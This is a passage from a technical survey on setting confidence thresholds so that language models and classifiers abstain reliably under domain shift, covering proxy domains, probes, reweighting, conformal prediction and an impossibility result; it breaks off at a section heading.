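At 20% risk, the error predictor trained with proxy labels answered 7.9 percentage points more of the questions than top probability did. A predictor trained only on SQuAD already gained 5.4 points over top probability, so most of the improvement did not depend on the proxy labels.

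Top probability did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. At a top probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. Passage length helped the error predictor correct for this because it differs a lot between the datasets. Without that input, the answer rate fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

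Almost all of the gain came from the familiar questions. Kamath and colleagues' breakdown at 20% risk implies that the model answered about 76% of the SQuAD questions with the error predictor, compared with 59% with top probability. With either score, it answered a little over a third of the unfamiliar questions and got about 40% of those wrong. When all the test questions came from one dataset, the error predictor had almost no advantage.

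Kamath and colleagues found these answer rates by drawing the risk-coverage curve for the test questions and reading off the highest answer rate at which the risk was within the limit. A developer would need target labels to do the same. The results therefore measure how well each score ranks the answers in the mix, but not whether a threshold fixed in advance would have kept the risk within the limit.

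A threshold set with SQuAD labels alone would have failed badly. The model got only 19% of the SQuAD questions wrong, so a developer who allowed a 20% error rate there could have let it answer every question. It would then have got about 40% of the even mix wrong.

The choice of proxy mattered too. TriviaQA and SearchQA were useful proxies for each other, probably because both take their passages from web snippets. No proxy helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But a proxy that improves ranking may still be unsuitable for setting a threshold. The SQuAD-trained model got 52% of TriviaQA questions wrong and 82% of SearchQA questions, so a threshold that is safe on TriviaQA could easily be too permissive for SearchQA.

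### Error predictors that read the model's internal state

Many newer error predictors are probes, which read a language model's internal activations, and they often fail on datasets they weren't trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on a single dataset had an AUROC of only 39% to 66% on others. An AUROC below 50% means that the probe scored wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Training on several datasets raised the AUROC to between 73% and 91% for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. These probes judged answers supplied by the researchers, which may be easier than judging answers the model wrote itself.

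The probe that performs best in its own domain does not always transfer best. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven benchmarks. Probes that used raw activations did well in their training domain but lost much of their lead elsewhere. Those that used simpler summaries, such as the ten highest output probabilities, kept more of their accuracy. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they had learned peculiarities of the training data.

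Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven benchmarks together and used them to check single claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Without any labels from these subjects, the probes did about as well as methods that compare five sampled outputs. No method was best across all models and subjects, and performance was close to chance for some combinations.

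Transfer also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes moved between three datasets without refitting. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but Gemma's and Qwen's did worse on average than that guess. Transfer is easier between similar tasks, as when Davidov and colleagues moved a probe between two sets of mathematics problems. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports reasonable transfer within a domain, especially in mathematics, but inconsistent transfer between domains.

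All of these results concern ranking or calibration, so they leave open where to put a moved probe's threshold.

### Predicting the risk from 20 unlabelled questions

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, used other domains to predict the threshold itself. Their method trains a second model to recognize what kind of questions it is looking at and to estimate the selective risk there:

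1. Mix several labelled domains in random proportions, for example 80% biology and 20% history.
2. Use the labels to calculate the selective risk at different thresholds on this mix.
3. Draw 20 questions from the mix and remove their labels.
4. Train the second model to predict the risk at ten thresholds from those 20 questions.
5. For a new domain, give it 20 unlabelled questions and choose a threshold at which the predicted risk is within the target.

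Li and colleagues repeated the first three steps to make 20,000 training mixes. During training, they penalized underestimates of the risk five times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, which made the predictions cautious.

They compared this with three simpler methods. One draws a single risk curve from all the training data, another averages the curves of the separate domains, and the third uses 20 labelled questions from the new mix. The table shows the share of test mixes in which the risk at the chosen threshold exceeded a 10% target. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The task covers ten genres in 15 languages, and each combination of genre and language counts as a domain.

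| Model and data | One curve for everything | Average of domain curves | 20 target labels | Predicted from 20 unlabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 36% | 22% | 53% | 15% |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 41% | 20% | 60% | 11% |
| LLaMA-30B, MMLU | 42% | 28% | 66% | 32% |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 45% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI, new domains | 37% | 37% | 57% | 26% |

The 20 labels gave the worst results because the method treated their observed error rate as the true rate, even though there were too few labels to certify a 10% target.

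Much of the improvement came from making the second model cautious. When Li and colleagues trained it to treat both kinds of error equally, violations for PaLM2-Large on MMLU rose from 15% to 32%, only slightly below the 36% for a single curve. The cautious version also kept fewer of the right answers than the single curve (80% compared with 88%), so a developer could probably get part of the benefit by making an ordinary threshold stricter.

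With the weaker LLaMA-30B, the predicted thresholds missed a 5% risk target in 48% of mixes. Averaging the domain curves missed it in only 6%, but kept just 9% of the right answers. Li and colleagues suspect that too few of the training mixes could reach a 5% risk at any threshold, so the second model had little to learn from.

Most of these tests used new mixes of subjects that were already in the training data. The last row is closer to a real move to a new domain, because Li and colleagues kept ten XNLI domains out of training. The violation rate on those domains was almost the same as on the familiar ones, which is encouraging. However, the task had not changed, and the training data still included every genre, in other languages. A violation rate of 26% is also far above the failure probability that users of certified thresholds usually accept.

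*Thermometer* (2024) has a similar design but a simpler output. It learns from many labelled tasks to predict a temperature from a new task's inputs. The temperature is a single number used to rescale a model's probabilities.

### A learned score with two proxy domains

In an October 2026 study, Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds fixed before the move to a new domain. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four source tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering ARC science questions. Their two proxy domains were SciQ, which is another set of science questions, and naming the emotion in a short message.

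They split the source and proxy calibration data into two halves. On one half, they fitted an error predictor and picked the candidate thresholds. The predictor had four inputs: the top probability, its lead over the runner-up, how evenly the model spread its probability, and the number of options. They used the other half, with 700 labelled examples, only to certify a threshold by fixed-sequence testing. Separate halves matter because a fitted score looks better on the labels it was fitted to than on new ones.

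The risk target and the failure probability were both 10%. Saeed and colleagues tested the thresholds in nine shifted environments:

- Four were new tasks: sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request, sorting financial tweets into 20 topics, answering MMLU questions, and sorting requests into 15 types or "none of the above".
- Two were the news task with some topics much more common than others.
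- Three were source tasks with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate.

They trained each model three times with different random seeds, which gave 27 tests per model. The tests reuse the same questions for every seed, so they amount to far fewer than 27 independent trials. The "pooled" thresholds in the table were set using the source and proxy labels together.

| Confidence score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B answer rate | Violations (of 27) | Qwen3-4B answer rate | Violations (of 27) |
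|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, pooled | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned score, pooled | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Learned score, source labels only | 35% | 4 | 61% | 6 |
| Learned score, stricter of source and proxy thresholds | 35% | 3 | 52% | 2 |
| Prediction sets with a single option | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |

On the smaller model, the learned score cut violations from 15 to 5 but lowered the answer rate by about five points. The prediction-set method had the highest answer rate and often exceeded the limit, as expected, because it controls set coverage rather than selective risk.

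The learned score ranked answers within an environment hardly any better than the other scores did. Whichever of these scores Saeed and colleagues used, the AUROC was 75% to 76% for the smaller model and 80% to 81% for the larger one. The benefit came from making scores more comparable between tasks, much as in the reading-comprehension experiment.

### Why 4 options and 77 options give different scores

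Top probability depends on how many rivals an option has. Suppose a model gives its favourite option 27 times as much probability as each of the others. With K options, the top probability is

27 / (27 + K − 1).

If a model's favourite answer is 27 times as likely as each rival, its probability is 90% with four options but only 26% with 77. A threshold of 80% would accept the first answer and refuse the second, even though the favourite's lead over each rival is the same.

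A longer list also contains more wrong options that the model may score above the right one. On the bank messages, the fine-tuned smaller model chose the right type of request 81% of the time from a list of 5, 62% from 20 and 19% from all 77. Even among its most confident 5% of answers on the bank messages and the tweets, between 30% and 60% were wrong.

Adding more options therefore lowers the top option's probability for a given lead over the others, and also makes confident errors more likely. These two effects may not cancel out, so the same score can correspond to very different error rates on different tasks.

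The learned score took the number of options into account, but its training tasks had only two to six. For longer lists it had to extrapolate, and the system often abstained on every input. In simulated streams from one training run, neither model answered any of the bank messages or tweets with the pooled threshold. The table counts these cases as successes because a system that answers nothing cannot violate its target.

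Abstaining on these two tasks was reasonable for the smaller model because so many of its most confident answers were wrong. But the system also abstained on every request when the larger model sorted requests into 15 types or "none of the above", which was wasteful. That model would have been right about 86% of the time, so the minimum abstention rate for a 10% error target was only 4%.

MMLU caused the opposite problem. It resembles the source tasks because it has four options, but it is harder. In the same streams, 27% of the smaller model's answers and 16% of the larger model's were wrong. The learned score therefore gave Qwen3-4B no threshold that was both safe and useful on any of the four new tasks in that run. The score's good overall record came from abstaining and from altered versions of the source tasks.

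A learned score can also do worse than top probability. Using top probability, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which Saeed and colleagues did not fine-tune, answered 49% of the shifted questions and stayed within the target in all nine environments. Using the learned score, it answered 48% and exceeded the target in two of them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Saeed and colleagues also tried to decide for each input whether it needed a stricter threshold. Their system compared the model's internal representation of the text with those of familiar inputs. If the text was too far from all of them, the system used the stricter of the source and proxy thresholds. Otherwise it used the source threshold.

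This routing changed little. On Qwen3-4B, the learned score had six violations with or without routing, and the answer rate moved by only 0.3 points. Saeed and colleagues explain that the proxy threshold was rarely stricter than the source threshold, so routing had nothing to change. That can't be the whole reason, because violations fell from six to two when they applied the stricter threshold to every input. The routing must have missed many of the inputs that needed the stricter threshold. For example, it could not detect altered options because it used only the text to be classified.

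Adding the distance from familiar inputs to the confidence score increased the number of violations. Across risk targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the total rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger one. Distance alone was almost useless for finding errors, with AUROCs of 54% and 50% respectively. Some unfamiliar tasks are easy, and the models still make confident mistakes on MMLU questions, which resemble familiar ones.

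Kamath and colleagues had seen the same problem. When they used the estimated chance that a question came from SQuAD as the confidence score, the system could answer only 38% of the mix at 20% risk, against 48% with top probability. The model still got many unfamiliar questions right, but with this score the system discarded those answers along with the wrong ones.

### Using the stricter of two thresholds

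The simplest rule in the table also has the fewest violations. The developer certifies one threshold on the source data and another on the proxy data, then uses the stricter of the two everywhere. This avoids a problem with pooled thresholds, where safe answers in one domain can offset risky ones in the other.

The extra caution barely lowered the smaller model's answer rate. It lowered the larger model's from 61% to 52% on shifted questions and from 94% to 84% on the source tasks. At a more relaxed 20% target, the smaller model's answer rate hardly fell with this learned score, but it fell by about 10 points with a fuller version that also checked the output format and whether reordering the options changed the answer.

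Saeed and colleagues found this rule only when they compared methods after the experiment, and they say it needs confirmation on other shifts. The evidence for it is weaker than the counts make it look. Compared with source labels alone, the rule avoided one violation on the smaller model and four on the larger, but five of the larger model's six violations with source labels came from a single seed. The source threshold in that run may have been too permissive, in which case a second threshold from other data gave another chance to correct the error. That protection would be useful even without a change of domain.

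The rule can help with a new domain only if at least one known domain needs a threshold strict enough for the new one. MMLU was still a problem. When Saeed and colleagues used the fuller score and switched to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm, the larger model's risk on MMLU was 12.5%.

### Zero violations at a 5% target

Saeed and colleagues' complete system, which combined the fuller score with source thresholds and routing, never violated the 5% risk target on either model. But it answered none of the shifted questions on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger one. In five of the six training runs, it also abstained on every source question.

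The calibration set was too small for this target. With a failure probability of 10%, certification requires at least 45 answers with no errors, or 77 with one error. The candidate thresholds let through between 60 and 350 of the 400 source examples set aside for certification. A threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%, and in four runs none did.

In another run, the scan stopped because the strictest candidate threshold failed, although more permissive ones would have passed. Using the first half of the calibration data to choose a better starting threshold could have avoided this and kept the certificate valid.

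Pooling the source and proxy labels gave the test more data. With the learned score and a pooled threshold at the same 5% target, the smaller model answered 20% of the shifted questions and the larger one about half, but they had four and seven violations respectively. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the answer rate, preferably reported separately for each environment.

### How many other domains are enough

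More labels from the same proxy give a more precise estimate of the risk in that proxy, but little information about how much risk varies between domains. The developer needs more domains to estimate that variation. Li and colleagues, for instance, made 20,000 mixes from MMLU, but the mixes came from only 57 subjects.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, applied to whole domains instead of single answers, gives a rough idea of how many domains are enough. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold and then tests it in d further domains, with enough labels in each to tell whether the risk exceeds the target. If the risk exceeds the target in none of them, then with 95% confidence the share of all such domains where it does is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/d).

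| Further domains tested, no violations | Upper bound on the share of domains with a violation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Two successful proxies are therefore weak evidence about a third domain. The calculation also assumes that the tested domains and the target are random draws from the same collection of domains, so a company that has tested ten kinds of customer question can't use the calculation to justify a move into medical advice.

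If few domains are available, the developer can hold out each one in turn, set the threshold on the rest and test it on the held-out domain. These trials share most of their data, so the bound above no longer applies exactly, but a failure in any of them is a useful warning.

When no other domain is available, the developer can alter the source data to imitate a shift. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a selector on many altered versions of the same data, including images. They trained it to accept cases where the model's predicted probability was reliable, even if that probability was low. On kinds of alteration it had not been trained on, the selector reduced calibration error compared with selecting by confidence. Fisch and colleagues warn that this improvement is not guaranteed for other shifts and depends on whether the developer can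 think of realistic alterations.

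## Reweighting source labels with unlabelled target questions

A developer who has unlabelled target questions can compare the source and target domains directly, rather than guess what the target will look like and alter the source data to imitate the shift. The developer can then give more weight to the kinds of source questions that are common in the target. Under covariate shift, the weighted source errors estimate the target risk.

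In the first invented example, the selective risk rose from 5.8% to 12.6% when the share of hard questions among the accepted answers went from 20% to 70%. Reweighting gives the same 12.6% without any target labels. Each answer to a hard question counts 70/20 = 3.5 times and each answer to an easy one 30/80 = 0.375 times, so the 4 errors on hard questions and 3 on easy ones add up to 15.1 errors among 120 weighted answers.

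These weights are density ratios, which measure how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. With two kinds of question, the developer can find the ratios by counting questions of each kind. Real questions rarely repeat word for word, so the developer has to estimate the ratios from how similar the questions are.

### From questions to weights

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this for multiple-choice questions. Their method, DS-CP, produces prediction sets:

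1. Convert each source and target question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the embedding which domain a question came from. For each source question, it gives a probability p that the question belongs to the target.
3. Turn this probability into a weight, w = p / (1 − p) × (number of source questions / number of target questions).
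4. Sort the source questions by the probability the language model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest.
5. Add a reserve weight at the bottom of the list, equal to the largest source weight. It stands for the new question, whose right answer might have any probability, and counts as the worst case.
6. Go down the list until the weights add up to 90% of the total, including the reserve. The probability at that point is the threshold, and each target question's set contains every option that reaches it.

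If the two domains supply the same number of questions, a source question with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4 and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. If the classifier can't tell the domains apart, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

Standard weighted conformal prediction sets the reserve to the new question's own weight, while DS-CP bases it only on the source questions. A target question unlike anything in the source can have a very large weight. Under the standard method, if that weight exceeds 10% of the total, the source weights add up to less than 90%, and the set has to contain every option. DS-CP's reserve doesn't depend on the new question, so the same threshold applies to every target question.

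DS-CP needs a batch of target questions before it can set that threshold. *COFACT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for controlling false claims in generated text, instead updates the density ratios during use.

### What the weighted labels are worth

Uneven weights make a labelled set less informative. Its effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose 90 of 100 source examples have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 59 and their squares to 250.9, so the 100 examples carry the information of about 14.

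With these weights, DS-CP's reserve is 5 and the total is 64. For 90% set coverage, the threshold must take in 57.6 of the 59 units of source weight, so it can miss the right answers to at most 14 light examples and no heavy ones. Coverage of 95% would require 60.8 units, more than the source examples have, so every set would contain all the options. Lin and colleagues prove that the reserve's share of the total lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), which are 7% and 21% here. The method therefore becomes more conservative as the effective sample shrinks.

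For an abstention threshold, the developer should calculate the effective sample size among the accepted answers. If a threshold accepts 60 of the light examples and none of the heavy ones, the effective sample size is 60. Accepting two heavy ones as well reduces it to five. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) compared two predictors of how many labels a certificate needs. In 640 simulated settings, the number of labels had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the unevenness of the weights among accepted answers, but only 0.03 with the effective sample size of the whole set. In a second group of simulations, the first correlation was only 0.50, partly because many settings hit the limit on sample size.

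Reweighting is therefore less reliable when the classifier separates the domains very well, because the few source questions it mistakes for target questions get almost all the weight. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) warn that density-ratio estimates become unstable when the domains overlap little. They build on kernel mean matching, which skips the classifier and chooses weights that make the source examples resemble the target on average.

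### Moves between 17 subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target of 90% set coverage. They used 16 open models, mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage was well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and removed much of the lower tail. It also made the sets larger, by an amount that Lin and colleagues call modest. They plot the results but give no table of the gains. Other embedding models and classifiers gave similar results.

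The number of pairs below 90% makes ordinary calibration look worse than it is. The benchmark has about 10,000 questions, or roughly 590 per subject, and at that sample size coverage varies by nearly two percentage points by chance alone. Even without a shift, almost half of the pairs would fall slightly below 90%. Each pair of subjects also appears in both directions. Moving to a harder subject tends to lower coverage and the reverse move tends to raise it, so the median can stay near 90% even when the shifts are large. The pairs far below 90% are much better evidence of failure.

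This symmetry also suggests that some of the improvement came from general caution. The median rose for every model, while pairs that already had enough coverage barely changed. A method that only corrected for the shift would have enlarged the sets for harder subjects and shrunk them for easier ones, leaving the median almost unchanged. The reserve probably contributed, since Lin and colleagues found that a smaller reserve could leave pairs with large shifts short of the target.

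They argue that DS-CP does more than enlarge every set, because coverage improved most where it had been lowest. But loosening every threshold by the same amount could have the same effect, since pairs with low coverage have more right answers left to include. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary sets of the same average size would show how much the weights contribute.

Reweighting can also fail to recover answers lost to an overly strict threshold. When Salem and colleagues moved the threshold from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC-Challenge, reweighting let Llama answer only about a fifth as many additional questions as calibration on ARC labels did.

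### Similar questions with different error rates

DS-CP assumes that questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions in both domains. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild independence conditions, coverage falls short of the target coverage by at most twice a weighted average of how much the source questions' score distributions differ from the target question's. If scores change gradually with the embedding, the shortfall is small when the heavily weighted source questions are close to the target question. But measuring the differences between the score distributions would require target labels.

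In an invented example, a system at some threshold gives 300 answers about accounting, 4% of them wrong, and 100 about tax, 8% of them wrong. In the target, three quarters of the accepted questions are about tax, so reweighting raises the estimated risk from 5% to 7%. This estimate is right if the error rate for each subject has stayed the same, as the method assumes, but without target labels a change in those rates can go unnoticed.

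Now suppose the tax rules have changed since the source questions were written. The model still gives the old answers with the same confidence and gets 24% of the tax questions wrong, so the true risk is 19%. The questions, scores and weights are the same as before, so reweighting still estimates the risk at 7%.

The embedding can also leave out what makes a question hard. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 1,734 × 2,489?" have similar meanings, but a model without a calculator is more likely to get the second one wrong. If the target has more long numbers, the error rate at a given embedding rises even though the error rate for each exact question has not changed. Adding the model's confidence score to the domain classifier's inputs would catch some of these differences if the model is less confident on the harder problems.

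### Weighted selective risk

Even when the assumption holds, DS-CP controls only set coverage, so its results do not apply to a system that gives one answer or none. Lin and colleagues warn against treating larger sets as a sign that the model has become reliable.

The same weights can be used to estimate selective risk. At a threshold t, the estimate for the target is

R(t) = Σ w e / Σ w,

where both sums run over the source answers with scores of at least t, and e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is at most α exactly when

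Σ w (e − α) ≤ 0.

The second form is easier to test because it is a sum of independent terms rather than a ratio. At a risk target of 10%, right answers with a total weight of 9w are needed to offset a wrong answer with weight w. If the system accepts all 100 examples from the earlier calculation, one error among the ten heavily weighted examples gives an estimated risk of 8.5%, and two give 17%.

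The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies, because it is valid only when all errors count equally. Liu and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound instead. They also tried a betting test, which certified thresholds at least as often as the Bernstein bound in all 1,024 of their simulated settings.

Large weights increase the number of labels needed, even if the developer knows the weights exactly. Aldirawi and colleagues show that if no weight exceeds W, their limit on the excess in average loss becomes W times as large, apart from a term that shrinks quickly as labels are added. With 100 candidate thresholds and a W of 5, the limit is 28 percentage points for 1,000 labels and 9 points for 10,000. The developer would need 250,000 labels to reach the 1.8 points that 10,000 give without a shift. Capping the largest weights lowers the limit but biases the estimate, because it undercounts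 questions that are much more common in the target than in the source.

Errors in the weights add to this. For any fixed threshold, Aldirawi and colleagues show that the estimated loss can be wrong by as much as the average absolute error of the weights. True density ratios average 1 over the source, so weights off by 0.2 on average could move the estimate by up to 20 percentage points. Aldirawi and colleagues leave a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

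Bai and Jin extend their two guarantees, on errors per question and on the average error rate in a batch, to covariate shift. Both remain exact when the weights are known. With estimated weights, they hold only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimates converge to the true weights. For some protection against bad weights, Bai and Jin also propose fitting a second model to predict the risk of each question, then adjusting the weights to satisfy a balancing condition based on those predictions. In the limit, the guarantee then holds if either the weights or the risk model is right.

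### The price of estimated weights

Liu and colleagues provide a finite-sample certificate for selective risk with estimated weights. They also certify a minimum answer rate, which the developer can check on unlabelled target questions. No method can certify every feasible case from a cap on the weights alone, however large the sample, so they also assume that the questions fall into a fixed number of cells and that all questions in a cell have the same density ratio. The developer estimates each ratio by counting the source and target questions in the cell, then makes the risk test stricter to allow for errors in the counts.

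They compared this certificate with one that uses the true weights. The sample sizes in the table come from one of the simulated settings.

| Result | True weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with a certified threshold (of 1,024) | 583 | 8 |
| Invalid certificates | 0 | 0 |
| Examples at which certification first succeeds | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Examples at which it always succeeds | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |

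Certifying reliably took 64 times as many examples when the weights were estimated as when they were known. Liu and colleagues note that the two procedures also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may explain only part of the increase. A plug-in method without the safeguards, and so without a guarantee, approved thresholds in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them it missed the target significantly more often than allowed.

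Using more cells makes the assumption more plausible but makes it harder to certify a threshold. With about a million examples, the procedure always certified a threshold with four cells, did so 72% of the time with eight, and never did with 16 or more. If the cells are too coarse, the certificate can be wrong. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues made the more error-prone questions within a cell more common. The estimated weights could not reflect this change, and the procedure issued invalid certificates, while the version with true weights remained valid.

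Liu and colleagues also moved thresholds from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, with a risk target of 10% and a minimum answer rate of 60%. The careful procedure certified no threshold in any of 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This was correct, since they later estimated from the target labels that Llama could answer only 5% of the questions within the risk target and DeepSeek only 21%. The plug-in method approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, with a selective risk of 28%. Because neither model had a suitable threshold, this test can't show how often the careful procedure would find one that exists. The simulations suggest that it would need far more examples than most benchmarks contain.

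### When only the class frequencies change

Reweighting needs much less data under label shift, because the developer has to estimate only one weight per class. The new class frequencies can be worked out from the model's predictions and its confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class when a given class is the right one. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of images with a tumour and 10% of healthy ones in the source, where half of the images show a tumour. In the target, it flags 24% of the images. If π is the share of target images with a tumour, then

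0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24,

so π is 20%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. Tumours have become 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common and healthy images 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common, and these are the class weights.

The developer multiplies the model's probability for each class by that class's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original probabilities were calibrated, an image with an 80% tumour probability in the source has only a 50% probability in the target. A system that requires 80% confidence after the adjustment needs a different threshold for each class on the original scale. It should diagnose a tumour only when the original tumour probability was at least 94%, and call an image healthy when the original healthy probability was at least 50%.

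The developer can also apply the class weights to the labelled source images and recalculate the selective risk. If the calibration set has 50 images of each class, the 100 labels have an effective sample size of 74, compared with 14 in the earlier example.

The weights are more precise when the model distinguishes the classes well. With 400 unlabelled target images, the flagged share has a standard error of about two percentage points. Dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates, 0.8 − 0.1, gives a standard error of about three points for the tumour share. For a classifier that flags 55% of tumours and 45% of healthy images, the standard error would be about 25 points, which makes the estimate useless. Errors in the confusion matrix would add to this.

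Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, estimate the frequencies in another way. They start with the source frequencies, adjust the probability for each target case, average the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeat. They tested this on film reviews and on photographs of cats and dogs, changing the ratio of positive to negative cases from 1:1 to 1:2. The system refused 30% of the cases, chosen to maximize the share of positives it could detect while wrongly flagging only 1% of the negatives. Adjusting the probabilities raised this share from 62% to 71% on the reviews and from 56% to 61% on the photographs.

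Before Shrikumar and colleagues adjusted the probabilities, an older method that tunes a separate threshold for each class on source data did nearly as well as the new method. With the adjustment, it fell from 70% to 59% on the reviews, and they suggest that its thresholds were fitted too closely to the source data. At a refusal rate of 15%, however, the adjustment helped this method too. A developer who adjusts the probabilities should therefore choose the threshold again, using the class-weighted source labels.

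Label shift is a natural assumption for tasks with fixed categories, such as the news topics that Saeed and colleagues made more or less common, but open-ended questions have no recurring classes to count. The class estimates also partly check the assumption. If the tumour classifier flagged only 5% of the target images, the equation would give a negative tumour share, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed. But a plausible result does not confirm the assumption. If a new scanner raised the false alarm rate to 24% and no patient had a tumour, the classifier would still flag 24% of the images, and the equation would still give a tumour share of 20%.

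## What unlabelled target data cannot show

Suppose two insurers plan to use the same question-answering system, and their customers ask the same questions. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence scores, but the insurers' policies differ, so 5% of the answers are wrong for the first insurer and 30% for the second. Without target labels, a developer has identical data for both insurers, so any method must produce the same threshold for both. More unlabelled questions would not help, because those would be identical too.

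### The impossibility theorem

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves a limit on prediction sets built from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. If a method must reach a coverage of 1 − α whatever the target labels turn out to be, its average set size in the worst case is at least (1 − α)K, where K is the number of possible labels. For 100 labels and 90% coverage, that is 90 labels per set, which is almost useless.

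The proof imagines a target in which chance alone decides the labels:

1. Keep the target inputs as they are, but pick the right label for each one at random, with all K labels equally likely.
2. The method has no access to these labels, so its sets can't depend on them. A set of s labels therefore contains the right one with probability s/K.
3. The set coverage is then the average set size divided by K.
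4. The coverage must be at least 1 − α, so the average set size must be at least (1 − α)K.

Large sets are appropriate when the labels are random. But without target labels, the method cannot distinguish this target from an easy one with the same inputs, so it has to return the same large sets for both.

The same idea gives a similar result for abstention, though this result is derived here and is not part of Doula's paper. For any list of questions, some possible labelling makes all the model's answers wrong, so a system that answers anything has a selective risk of 100% under that labelling. A method that must keep selective risk within α for every labelling, with a failure probability of δ, must therefore abstain on everything in at least a share 1 − δ of calibration samples. A limit on errors per question asked is slightly less severe, because the system can answer a share α of the questions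 and stay within the limit even if all those answers are wrong.

Practical methods get around these results by assuming something about how the target labels relate to the data the developer has. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the target error rate can be worked out only if the assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. They also show that assuming covariate shift can give a different error rate from assuming label shift on the same data.

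The tumour classifier from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. In the source, half the images show a tumour, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the healthy ones. In the target, it flags 24% of the images.

| Assumption | Overall error rate | Flagged images that are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: tumours are rarer but look the same | 12.0% | 33% |
| Covariate shift: a flag is as reliable as before | 16.5% | 11% |

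The unlabelled images fit both assumptions, but a hospital that accepts false alarms in up to 20% of flagged images would reject the classifier under the first and use it under the second.

### Recording the same scene with two sensors

A change of sensor can provide extra information. A company that replaces a camera can run the old and new ones side by side and record the same scenes with both. Even if nobody labels these pairs, both recordings of a scene have the same right label. Doula uses such pairs to carry a calibration from the old sensor to the new one:

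1. Train a network on the pairs to translate a source recording into the matching target recording, for example a sharp photograph into a blurred one.
2. Translate the labelled source examples and keep their labels.
3. Run the target model on the translated examples and note the probability it gives to each right label.
4. Compare the model's confidence on translated examples with its confidence on real target recordings. The gap is the largest amount, at any confidence level, by which the share of translated examples reaching that level exceeds the share of real ones.
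5. Add an allowance for sampling error to the gap, and subtract the total from α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right label.
6. Calibrate the prediction sets on the translated examples, using what remains of α.

Suppose 70% of the translated images reach a confidence of 0.8, compared with 66% of the real ones, and this four-point gap is the largest at any confidence level. With 10,000 images of each kind, the sampling allowance is 2.7 points. Subtracting both from an α of 10% leaves 3.3%, so the developer calibrates the prediction sets to contain the right label for 96.7% of the translated images. This leaves room for the real ones to be harder. A gap in the other direction would suggest that the real images are easier, so it would need no correction.

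The guarantee assumes a link between confidence and error. The model may give the right labels lower probabilities on real recordings than on translated ones, but the difference between the two distributions of these probabilities must be no larger than the confidence gap plus some slack ε. If this holds and the total correction is no larger than α, the set coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, at the confidence level chosen for the sampling allowance. The slack is zero if, for instance, right labels get lower probabilities as confidence falls, and translated examples are never easier than real ones with the same confidence.

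The two insurers are an example of how the assumption can fail. Their confidence distributions are identical, so the measured gap is zero and ε must account for the entire difference in errors. Doula acknowledges that shifts that leave confidence unchanged are hard to detect without target labels.

A company with two working sensors may not need the assumption. If the labelled scenes still exist, it can record them again with the new sensor to get labelled target examples. An expert could also label some of the pairs by looking at whichever recording is easier to read. Translation is most useful when the labelled scenes are gone and new labels are expensive.

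### Results on photographs and satellite images

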